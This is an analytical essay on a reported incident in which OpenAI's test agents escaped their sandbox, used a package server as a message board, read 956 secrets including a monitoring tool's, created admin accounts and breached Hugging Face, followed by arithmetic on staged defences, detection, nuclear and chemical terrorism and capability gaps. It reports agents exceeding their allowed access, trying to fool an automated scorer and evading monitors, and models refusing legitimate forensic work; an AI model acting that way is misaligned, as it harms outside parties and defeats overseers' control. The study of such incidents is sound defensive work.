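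The same round of repairs delayed the agents by about two days at one stage and about a week at another. At the later-recovered stage, administrator access to the package server, agents tried to get back in on 9 July and failed. They succeeded on 13 July by using a different flaw.

### 17,600 actions, most of them useless

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and says in its timeline that most of them "went nowhere". Some of the actions prepared a base outside both companies, so not all were attempts to get past Hugging Face's defences. The agents often worked in temporary environments that started from scratch each time, but they rebuilt their tools and went back to earlier leads.

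| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity, as noze summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment, setting up communications |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through Hugging Face's clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing access, cleaning up |

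On the busiest day the agents averaged 320 actions an hour. CrowdStrike says a person working by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour, so the agents matched about eight people, but they were far below the 1,500 an hour CrowdStrike gave for ARTEX. The true number was higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. Speed seems to have mattered less than persistence and breadth. Hugging Face says that a capable human could have found and used the same flaws, but the agents tried so many paths that they eventually found a chain that worked across several systems.

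The attacker's AI use cost an estimated $100,000, according to *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* by Evron, who hosted a briefing by the company's staff. By comparison, the hacker who used Cairn against online shops spent about $50 per success. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI credits to analyse the agents' messages and transcripts, which covered more than the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of this reading.

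### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong at least four times.

| Warning | What staff found | What they decided | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report records no decision | Agents gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic crashed the server |
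| 5 July | A takeover of the package server | Repair the server, then resume cyber tests on 7 July | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions, again from ExploitGym | Stop ExploitGym | Agents carried on for five and a half hours, until staff began to stop the runs |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to explain as a problem of too many alarms. A monitoring tool raised the alert, and the people who investigated it worked out that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the network. They then let the run continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working normally. If so, the investigators mistook the alert for one of the benign triggers that fill other security teams' queues.

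On 5 July the responders acted against the server, not the agents. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response did not yet realise that a message board existed, or why it mattered. The on-call staff had identified one eight days earlier. The people who approved the restart evidently either did not know this or did not think it important enough to delay the restart.

Even on 19 July, when staff acted on the same day as the alert, the agents did a lot before anyone stopped them. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had begun reading secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 in total, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began shutting down the runs at 17:37, and in the early hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

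OpenAI did not learn from any of the four warnings that its agents were inside Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible because Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials.

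### The weekend at Hugging Face

The agents got into Hugging Face on a Saturday. SANS, a security training organisation, published an account by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for security chiefs. Lee explains that each early probe looked unimportant on its own and fell below the threshold for alerting a person. Hugging Face used a language model to sort its alerts, and says that linking these weak signals revealed the break-in. The false-alarm arithmetic predicted this benefit from combining signals.

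Detection came late, however. noze reports that several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack, but the system did not raise their severity as it should have, so the signals were not connected while the attack was under way. Evron's notes from the briefing also record that alerts went off "at wrong criticality level". Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes, any day of the week, which suggests that nobody got such a page that weekend.

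The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off the agents' access. That was 46 hours after the agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server and nearly 58 hours after they first extracted its files. They gained administrator access less than 13 hours after that first command. Cutting them off within six hours of the first command would have stopped them before they obtained the credential that opened several clusters.

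When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. According to Lee, it also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because the agents had scattered test code that responders could not distinguish from real malware. Lee says agents can't easily tell false credentials from real ones, and therefore recommends decoys for the next such attack.

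### Did the stages fail, or did the defenders?

On a pessimistic reading, the incident refutes the argument that an attack's many stages protect the defender. The agents completed every stage they needed to, escaping their test environment, reaching the internet, finding credentials, running code at another company, gaining control of its machines and copying data out. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that the best models without added guardrails will find a way in wherever one exists. OpenAI warns organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks proceed in a straight line or need constant human direction.

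The attack also had fewer independent stages than it appeared to. One package server gave the agents their route to the internet, their message board and a place to store stolen keys, which made it a common cause of failure for several of OpenAI's defences. At Hugging Face, someone had mistakenly given one shared account control over several clusters, so a single credential opened them all.

The incident can also be read more optimistically. OpenAI states that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also finds that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. The agents were noisy enough to crash a server. Hugging Face detected and contained them before it knew whose they were, and the only customer content they reached was solutions to hacking exercises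 in five datasets. The lockout also seems to have held, because OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July, although its agents remained active until 19 July. But so many of them had stopped by Monday 13 July, for whatever reason, that the lockout faced a much weaker attack than it would have on Saturday.

OpenAI also stresses that it had turned off the safeguards its customers' models run with. After the incident, it built a test of how often agents attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software from its coding product cut the rate of such attacks by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

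These results are evidence about how often such a campaign begins, but much weaker evidence about whether defenders could stop one that had begun. The number of copies also matters. If a hundredfold drop applied equally to joining the message board, about 12 agents would have joined instead of 1,200, and one agent was enough to start the board. A dozen agents would have been far less dangerous, and the board might never have grown. But a person who wanted to attack Hugging Face would leave the safeguards off.

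I think the evidence fits neither reading neatly. OpenAI had four warnings, but only one led to a decision that ended the activity, so the detection rate in the retry formula should be about a quarter of what the sensors alone would suggest. Four warnings are a tiny sample, and OpenAI may have missed other signs, but these four show a problem with how people responded to alarms. That is more hopeful for defenders than an undetectable attacker, because organisations can change their rules for responding.

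OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an agent's activity if they are paged about a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, staff would have been expected to pause the run of 27 June. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it made the assessment, and a page alone would have achieved no more than the alert of 27 June did.

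The agents were also easier opponents than a determined enemy in two ways. Wijk and colleagues found that they were trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were also fairly careful. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had only simulated every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud services. An attacker that hid from the security team would probably have set off fewer alarms, and one that wanted to do damage would have had about two days to do it.

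It's also unclear whether the campaign achieved its goal, even though the agents got through every technical barrier. OpenAI says that the agents achieved their objectives, but Wijk and colleagues found that interest in Hugging Face faded partly because nothing there helped with fooling the scorer.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests they had been told were simulations. A configuration mistake had already connected those models to the internet, so the cases show similar recklessness but are weaker evidence on whether a series of barriers can contain an AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents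 across all the major AI developers.

### Turning off the whole family

When OpenAI finally acted against the agents themselves, it also stopped copies that had never touched the message board. By 23 July it had shut down every known workload that used the internal research model's family and had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. So when an AI runs on its developer's computers, one instance's recklessness can lead the developer to stop every instance, which is the defender's best case in the retry arithmetic.

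This best case came late. Agents had been inside the package server since 26 June, and the first warning had come a month before that. One detection can stop every copy only if the defender knows where all the copies are. OpenAI had made this model, yet it missed one lightly used version and took six days to find it, shutting it down on 29 July.

Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild machines, but it could not shut down the agents, because they ran on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face did not know this for a week. Some of the locked-out agents treated the refusals as a temporary fault and waited for the service to come back. If a criminal had been running the agents on a downloaded model, no one could have withdrawn the weights.

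The shutdown did not cover every model that took part, either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, was already public and remained available with its usual safeguards. The agents that broke back into the package server on 19 July ran a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. By December, GPT-6 Astra had captured the hardened Zero Energy network in every completed run. OpenAI had retired one model, but its successors were at least as capable of this kind of attack.

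## Attacks outside computing, where a failed attempt costs more

The agents that attacked Hugging Face lost very little from thousands of failed actions. An attack meant to kill huge numbers of people would probably also need physical stages. Somebody would have to obtain materials, make a weapon, move it and use it, and a failure at any of these stages can use up money, months or people.

| Failed try | What it uses up | Who may notice | What the attacker keeps |
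|---|---|---|---|
| A login | Seconds | The target, if it watches for failed logins | Nearly everything |
| A production run in a private laboratory | Materials, and days to months of skilled work | Usually only the attacker's own people | Equipment, staff and whatever the failure taught |
| An approach to a possible recruit or seller | A contact and some secrecy | The person approached, who may tell the police or work for them | Little, if that person reports it |
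| An attack on the public | The weapon, and often the attackers' freedom | Everyone, if somebody recognises it as an attack | Any people and weapons in reserve |

The laboratory run is the most like computing, because the attacker can fail in private and keep its progress, but it is slow. If a run takes a month and works one time in ten, an attacker with one laboratory needs ten months on average. Ten laboratories would cut that to about six weeks, but each would need its own equipment and staff, any of which could expose the plot.

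### Twenty barriers to a nuclear bomb

The closest precedent for the staged argument is a long dispute about whether terrorists could build and set off a nuclear bomb. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010), the political scientist John Mueller lists twenty barriers they would have to overcome, such as bribing insiders who might betray them and keeping a skilled team together in secret for months. If they had a 50% chance at each barrier, which Mueller considers generous, they would succeed less than once in a million attempts. At one in three per barrier, the chance falls to less than one in three billion.

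Mueller gives both figures "per attempt" and doesn't work out what happens if terrorists keep trying. The omission hardly matters at his odds, since terrorists would need about 727,000 attempts at the whole chain to have an even chance of succeeding once. He also expects few attempts, because he thinks terrorists who went through the same list would find it too discouraging.

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, does count attempts. In Bunn's example, two groups each have a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or the material for one. That is 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade. They may try theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market or a friendly state, and the average chance of success is 20%. A group that succeeds then has a 40% chance of making a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it.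 The chance that one attempt ends in an explosion is therefore

0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 5.6%

and the chance of at least one explosion in ten years is

1 − 0.944⁶ ≈ 29%

The next table shows how the answer changes with the inputs.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% (Bunn's example) | 6 | 29% |
| 5.6% | 12 | 50% |
| 1.4% (Bunn's odds of getting material and of making a bomb, both halved) | 6 | 8% |
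| About one in a million (Mueller's twenty barriers at 50%) | 6 | 1 in 175,000 |
| About one in a million | 600 | 1 in 1,750 |

Retries therefore explain very little of the disagreement. Even if terrorists made a hundred times as many attempts, Mueller's odds would still give a far lower risk than Bunn's. The disagreement comes from the chance of passing each barrier. Twenty barriers would give Bunn's 5.6% if the terrorists passed each one about 87% of the time. Raising that chance from 50% to 87% makes an attempt nearly 60,000 times more likely to succeed.

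Mueller's 50% may also be an average across groups that differ greatly, like the skilled and clumsy intruders in the earlier example. If a group has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being able to pass each barrier 90% of the time, and otherwise passes each half the time, its chance of passing them all is about one in 800.

Bunn later compared two sets of inputs in slides. One gave a ten-year risk of 27% and the other 0.78%, a difference of about 35 times. The odds of making and delivering a bomb account for a factor of 3.5, and the remaining factor of ten comes from the number of attempts and the odds of getting the material.

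History is of limited use in choosing the inputs. Bunn counted three to six known attempts to acquire a bomb or its material over fifteen years, and no confirmed raid by terrorists that was clearly meant to steal either. But he notes that some research reactors with suitable material had little more than a night watchman and a fence. At such places, the absence of theft probably reflects how few groups tried more than how strong the defences were. Bunn suggests that terrorists may not have known which sites held the material, or may have feared the manhunt that would follow. An AI could help them identify the sites, but a theft would still set off a manhunt.

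Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, consider any single estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism misleading because published estimates vary so widely. The annual probabilities they cite range from one in three billion to more than one in two. Part of that gap comes from mixing units. Mueller's one in three billion is a chance per attempt, while Graham Allison, whose book is the source for the high figure, predicted an attack within a decade. RAND's *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (2008) also treats such estimates as perceptions rather than predictions. Downes and Hobbs still find the models useful for identifying disagreements, and want more research on how terrorists adapt to security measures.

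### Defences that often fail

Levi (2007), in *On Nuclear Terrorism*, argues that a defence can work well even if none of its parts is reliable. Guards, police, intelligence services and border checks each stop only some plots, but a plot has to get past all of them. The Times Higher Education review of the book, *Fear the attacker but don't panic*, describes Levi's terrorist as short of resources, afraid of failure and as likely as anyone to blunder.

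In Bunn's model, modest improvements can together halve the risk. Suppose better counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%. The ten-year risk then falls from 29% to about 15%. Bunn gives 9.4%, but that calculation mistakenly starts from the 3.4% risk per year instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt. The yearly risk already reflects the small number of attempts, so the calculation counts it twice.

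The defences Levi describes also work partly by deterring people. A group that expects to fail and lose its members and money may never start. Bunn similarly suggests that better security would reduce both the number of attempts and how often they succeed. But he warns that a determined group might respond by recruiting more people and planning more carefully.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented example of a group that failure did not deter. It released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. The main study of how the cult got that far is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig and his colleagues interviewed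 key members at length, including some in prison or on death row.

The cult tried several kinds of weapon. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* records that it repeatedly tried and failed to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian nuclear technology. The cult's biological programme was the largest that investigators have found outside a government, and it failed too. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that these repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. It made more than a dozen known chemical and biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. Some of the chemical attacks killed people, but none of the biological attacks is known to have killed anyone.

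In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains the difference by saying that biological work needs a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow written instructions. This limits what copies of an AI could do, because software can copy instructions instantly but a person usually has to practise to acquire a feel for laboratory work. A model can coach that person through each failure, which may shorten the practice, but somebody still has to do it.

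Aum's failures were also expensive. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism*, a later version of Mueller's argument, cites an estimate that the cult spent $30 million on its sarin programme alone. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so the same money would pay for about 180,000 runs at that price. But the cult was rich enough to keep paying, and it needed only one of its programmes to work.

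The police had several chances to stop the cult before the subway attack. In the summer of 1993, people living near one of its buildings in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. The smell came from an attempted biological attack, but nobody outside the cult knew that until members confessed after the subway attack. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. This time the authorities knew that sarin had been used, but the police suspected a local man who had reported the emergency. Late that year investigators found traces linked to sarin near one of the cult's main sites.

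Even then the police did not raid the cult for about four months. They were wary of acting against a registered religious organisation, and forces in different prefectures were investigating different parts of the case. The delay resembles the one at OpenAI, where staff traced an alarm to its source and let the run continue.

The cult's leaders learned that raids were coming and attacked the underground partly to divert the police. A defender who alarms an attacker without stopping it may therefore cause it to attack sooner. Haste probably also made this attack less deadly. The police raided the cult two days after the attack and arrested its leader in May, which ended its campaign.

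### Needing to be lucky only once

The best-known slogan for the attacker's advantage is "We have only to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always." The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland, declared this after it bombed a Brighton hotel in October 1984. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying there for her party's conference. Five people died, but Thatcher was unhurt. The American Spectator's *'We Have Only To Be Lucky Once'* recounts that the bombers had planted the device three weeks earlier.

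The IRA was never lucky in that sense. In February 1991 it fired mortar bombs at Downing Street while Thatcher's successor, John Major, was meeting his cabinet, and again the prime minister survived. It later set off very large bombs in London and Manchester, called a lasting ceasefire in 1997 and formally ended its armed campaign in 2005, with Northern Ireland still part of the United Kingdom.

The slogan's arithmetic is sound, but it depends on many attempts. If each serious attempt on a prime minister had a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 36% after two attempts and 99% after twenty. The IRA could keep trying for years because it could replace members who were caught, but it could not try twenty times. Each attack took people, planning and secrecy, and the police and bodyguards learned from each one. Killing a prime minister would also have been only one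 step towards the IRA's political goal.

Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?*, a column about Mueller's work, reverses the slogan for nuclear plots, where the terrorists need everything to go right and the defenders need only one part of the plot to fail. Bejtlich's intruder's dilemma is a similar reversal.

### What copies can and cannot speed up

Many copies of an AI could plan, look for suppliers and write to possible recruits at the same time. This would speed up the search, but it would not make each approach less likely to be reported. Suppose each person approached has a 5% chance of agreeing to help and a 1% chance of making a report that ends the campaign. By the retry formula, an AI that approaches people one at a time has a 5/6 chance (about 83%) of finding one helper before anyone reports it, but only a 16% chance of finding ten.

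Approaching a hundred people at once would yield about five recruits, but there would be a 63% chance that at least one person made such a report. A burst of attempts in computing can finish before anyone responds, whereas this plot would still need months of physical work when the report arrived.

Buying illegal goods carries a similar risk, because police can pose as buyers or sellers. According to the Cato Institute, nearly all known thieves of highly enriched uranium were caught while trying to sell it, and none had a buyer waiting. Bunn cautions that competent thieves with real buyers may not get caught. He recommends more police stings, which work like the decoys that defenders plant on computer networks. A hundred copies of an AI looking for sellers would run into a sting sooner than one copy would.

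An attacker can keep some physical progress even when later steps fail. Bunn points out that stolen nuclear material could be anywhere once it has left the site, and that finding it is vastly harder than guarding it. A defender therefore gains more by stopping the theft than by relying on later barriers, however many there are.

An attacker might avoid recruiting accomplices by hiring people who don't know what they are helping with. The operators in Anthropic's 2025 case split their attack into tasks that each looked harmless to Claude, and the same trick could work on human contractors. According to a 1977 US government study quoted by Bunn, a group could hire workshop facilities for part of a bomb project "without arousing suspicion". People who suspect nothing have no reason to call the police, so hiring them this way removes many of the witnesses that Mueller's argument depends on. It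 works less well for tasks whose purpose is obvious to anyone with the skill to do them.

Automated laboratories, which run experiments on instructions sent over the internet, could further reduce the number of people an attacker needs. They could also make physical work more like software, since a customer could order many runs at once. But the laboratory's operator sees every order and controls every machine. An operator that checks orders properly can refuse requests from all the AI's copies at once, as a developer can by switching off the model. An attacker with its own automated laboratory would avoid that check, but it would first have to buy or build the laboratory.

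Parallel copies help least with stages that take a fixed time or depend on a scarce material, skilled manual work, or people keeping the plan secret for a long time. They help most with written work, such as planning and correspondence. An AI that is much better at the written work could still fail at the physical stages, but it might choose a plan with fewer of them.

### When a failed attempt warns the public

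A failed attack helps defenders only if somebody recognises it as an attack, connects it to the right attacker and acts before the next attempt. The 1993 release in Tokyo went unrecognised because it hurt nobody and seemed to be just a bad smell. The attack at Matsumoto was obvious, but the police suspected the wrong person. The Brighton bomb met all three conditions, since it was unmistakably an attack, the IRA claimed it, and later party conferences had much tighter security. Even so, the IRA's campaign did not end quickly.

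An attacker's chance of eventually succeeding depends heavily on how often a failed attempt leads someone to stop it. This example uses Bunn's 5.6% chance of success per attempt and assumes the attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped. If half of all failed attempts ended the campaign, the attacker would eventually succeed 11% of the time, compared with 37% if only one in ten did.

Attacks that hurt people are hard to ignore, so a partly successful attack may give a better warning than a complete failure. The warning doesn't help much if the weapon is a contagious disease, because even a small outbreak could keep growing after the attacker has stopped. If an AI worked through hired people, the police might arrest them and close the case without learning that the same software was already hiring others.

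## How large a capability gap makes the stages stop mattering

A far more capable attacker could beat a staged defence in two ways. The stages may all be real but so easy for the attacker that it passes each one almost every time. Or the list of stages may be wrong, because the attacker takes a route nobody listed, gets through several stages in one move, already has legitimate access, or controls the tools that raise the alarm. Arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much skill makes the stages easy, but not of how much makes the list wrong, because nobody can put a probability on a route they haven't thought of.

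### A lead in rating points

Chess players measure gaps in skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Leaving draws aside, a player with a lead of D points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

That is 50% for equal players, 76% for a lead of 200, and 91% for a lead of 400.

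If each try at a stage is treated as a game between attacker and defender, the attacker must win about 91% of its games to have an even chance of passing seven stages with one try at each. That takes a rating lead of about 390 points. If the attacker gets four tries per stage and keeps its progress, it needs to win only 45% of its games, which it can do when rated about 40 points below the defender. Retries are therefore worth about 430 points in this illustration.

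| Attacker's lead | Passes all seven stages, one try each | Passes all seven, four tries each |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | 0.005% | 6% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 64% |
| 200 | 15% | 98% |
| 400 | 51% | More than 99.9% |
| 800 | 93% | More than 99.9% |

Real attackers and defenders have no such rating. They don't play thousands of comparable games, and an attacker who is good at stealing passwords may be poor at hiding. The scale is useful only because it puts skill, retries and the number of stages into the same units.

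In those units, an attacker with one try per stage needs a lead of about 390 points for an even chance of passing all seven stages, 520 for fourteen and 640 for twenty-eight. Doubling the number of stages raises the required lead by only about 120 points, so a defender can't keep up with a fast-improving attacker for long by adding more stages of the same kind. To pass all seven stages 99% of the time with one try at each, the attacker needs a lead of about 1,140 points.

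### How detection shrinks the gain

The 430 points are based on the assumption that a failed try has no consequences for the attacker. An alternative assumption is that some share of failed tries leads the defender to end the campaign.

| Share of failed tries that end the campaign | Lead needed for an even chance, four tries per stage | What the retries are worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38 | 431 points |
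| 10% | 44 | 349 |
| 25% | 156 | 237 |
| 50% | 273 | 120 |
| All | 393 | 0 |

Under the retry formula, unlimited retries are worth 400 points to the attacker if the defender catches one failure in ten, and 120 points if the defender catches one in two.

Retries also help less when a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If attack stages followed the same pattern, and the model passed the mixed ones half the time, it would have a 50% chance of passing a stage in one try. Four tries would raise this to 65%, compared with 94% if every try were independent. Its chance of passing all seven stages would rise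 from 0.8% to about 5%, rather than to the 64% in the table. An attacker with only one try at each stage would have the same 5% chance if it had a lead of about 100 points.

The table also leaves out the chance that a successful try is noticed. In a real intrusion, an attacker can get through a stage and still leave a trace. If it never fails a stage but has a 10% chance of being noticed and shut out at each one, it completes seven stages only 48% of the time. Being better than the defender at getting in doesn't make the stages easy unless the attacker is also similarly better at hiding, or finishes before anyone responds.

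A faster attacker can rely less on hiding. Both Astra models captured the Zero Energy network in every completed run, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. A security team would have had about a third as long to stop the newer model.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models this race between detection and progress, and finds that small changes in the defender's relative speed have an exponential effect on how many attacks it can withstand. The retry formula behaves the same way. If detection and success are equally fast at each of seven stages, one attack in 128 gets through. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, one in 17 gets through, and the defender would need twelve stages to get back to one in 128. But the paper points out that defenders can deliberately slow some things down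 by requiring a person's approval for risky actions, limiting the rate of transfers, or locking accounts. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

### Chess with a piece missing

Chess gives some evidence on whether skill can overcome a bad starting position, because a strong engine can play a human with one of its own pieces removed. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a six-game match 5–1 against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight.

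Five-to-one odds correspond to a lead of 280 rating points. Smerdon's rating was about 2,500, so Komodo without its knight played at about 2,200. Engine lists rated it well above 3,000 with all its pieces. The missing knight therefore seems to have lowered the engine's playing strength by around a thousand points, which was enough to protect a much weaker player. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six games, and engine and human ratings don't share a common scale.

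The protection has shrunk since then. Versions of Leela Chess Zero, another engine, that were trained to play with a piece missing have beaten grandmasters at knight odds in fast games. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, and against the best replies a player who is a knight down loses. An engine trained for odds games learns to keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes, which people make more often when they are short of time. The same handicap can therefore decide a slow game but not a fast one, much as a security team's head start is worth more when it has hours to respond.

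The chess comparison understates the risk that an attacker will do something missing from the defender's list of stages. When Smerdon played the engine, both players could see the whole board, and he knew every kind of move the rules allowed. The engine couldn't add a piece or change what he saw.

### When the list of stages is wrong

The router mistake on the Zero Energy range is a small example. According to Help Net Security, it let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could skip the stage of breaking into the company's external machines. Exploiting the mistake took skill, but it was an ordinary oversight of a kind common in real networks.

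An unlisted route sets a minimum on the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each of the usual seven stages, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker has some other route that always works. The total chance of success is then about 5.7%, over seven times what it would be without the other route. Doubling the number of listed stages would only reduce it to 5.0%.

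Merged stages and legitimate access leave an attacker with fewer stages to pass, which raises its chance of success even if it is no better at the stages that remain. In July 2026, one shared credential opened several of Hugging Face's clusters, so barriers that looked separate failed together. If three of seven stages merge into one, the baseline chance of success rises from 0.8% to 3.1%. An AI that a company already uses to write code or run its servers can skip the stages of getting in. If that removes four of the seven stages, the chance is 12.5%.

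An attacker's control over the alarms is worse for the defender because it affects every stage. An attacker that can silence the monitoring system regains all the points that detection had taken away. The agents in the July case read some of the monitoring tool's secrets, although OpenAI doesn't report that they disabled it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer models are harder to monitor.

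All of these can happen with an attacker no cleverer than its opponents. They are more likely with a more capable attacker, which searches more of the possible routes, but there's no particular lead at which a list of stages becomes wrong, and some lists are wrong already.

### How far behind attackers' models are

For a human attacker, the gap depends partly on which models the attacker can get. Companies can monitor customers who use their models online and close their accounts, so models that anyone can download matter most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, for the research group Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) estimates that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, scored where the leading closed models had scored six to seven months earlier.

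Other estimates are similar. The security company Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability, where downloadable models do somewhat better.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
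| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo (American) | 177 days |

The same lag in months means a wider gap in ability when models improve faster. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November for the evaluator METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model six to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to a quarter as long. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the doubling time for cyber tasks was eight months.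 At that slower pace, the same lag would leave a model handling tasks more than half as long.

METR estimates horizons by fitting a curve of the same shape as the Elo formula, so horizons can be converted very roughly into Elo points. If a model completes tasks of a certain length half the time and tasks a fifth as long 80% of the time, each doubling of its horizon adds about 100 points. A lag of six to seven months is then about 170 to 200 points. That is less than half the 430 points that four independent tries add when failure carries no penalty, but more than the 120 they add when half of failures end the campaign. So the lag may protect a defender who catches many failures, but do little for one who catches hardly any.

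An attacker can also make up for an older model by spending more. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours on offensive tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus also estimated that the horizon on these tasks doubles every 5.7 months, so the larger budget raised it by as much as about ten months of progress would. This result comes from one model, and the gain may be smaller for others.

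Cheaper models make such spending easier. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a test by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives at $17 to $46 per run, and a downloadable DeepSeek model completed 73% at $2 to $3. The gap was larger on the harder network, where the models had to get from one organisation into another. There the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21. The price of one OpenAI run would buy at least five DeepSeek runs, but the extra runs help only if the DeepSeek model doesn't miss the same ten objectives every time.

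The doubling time is fairly solid for the tasks that METR measures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and it never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

It is more doubtful that the tasks resemble real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier and that AI's time horizons on it are much shorter, citing OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

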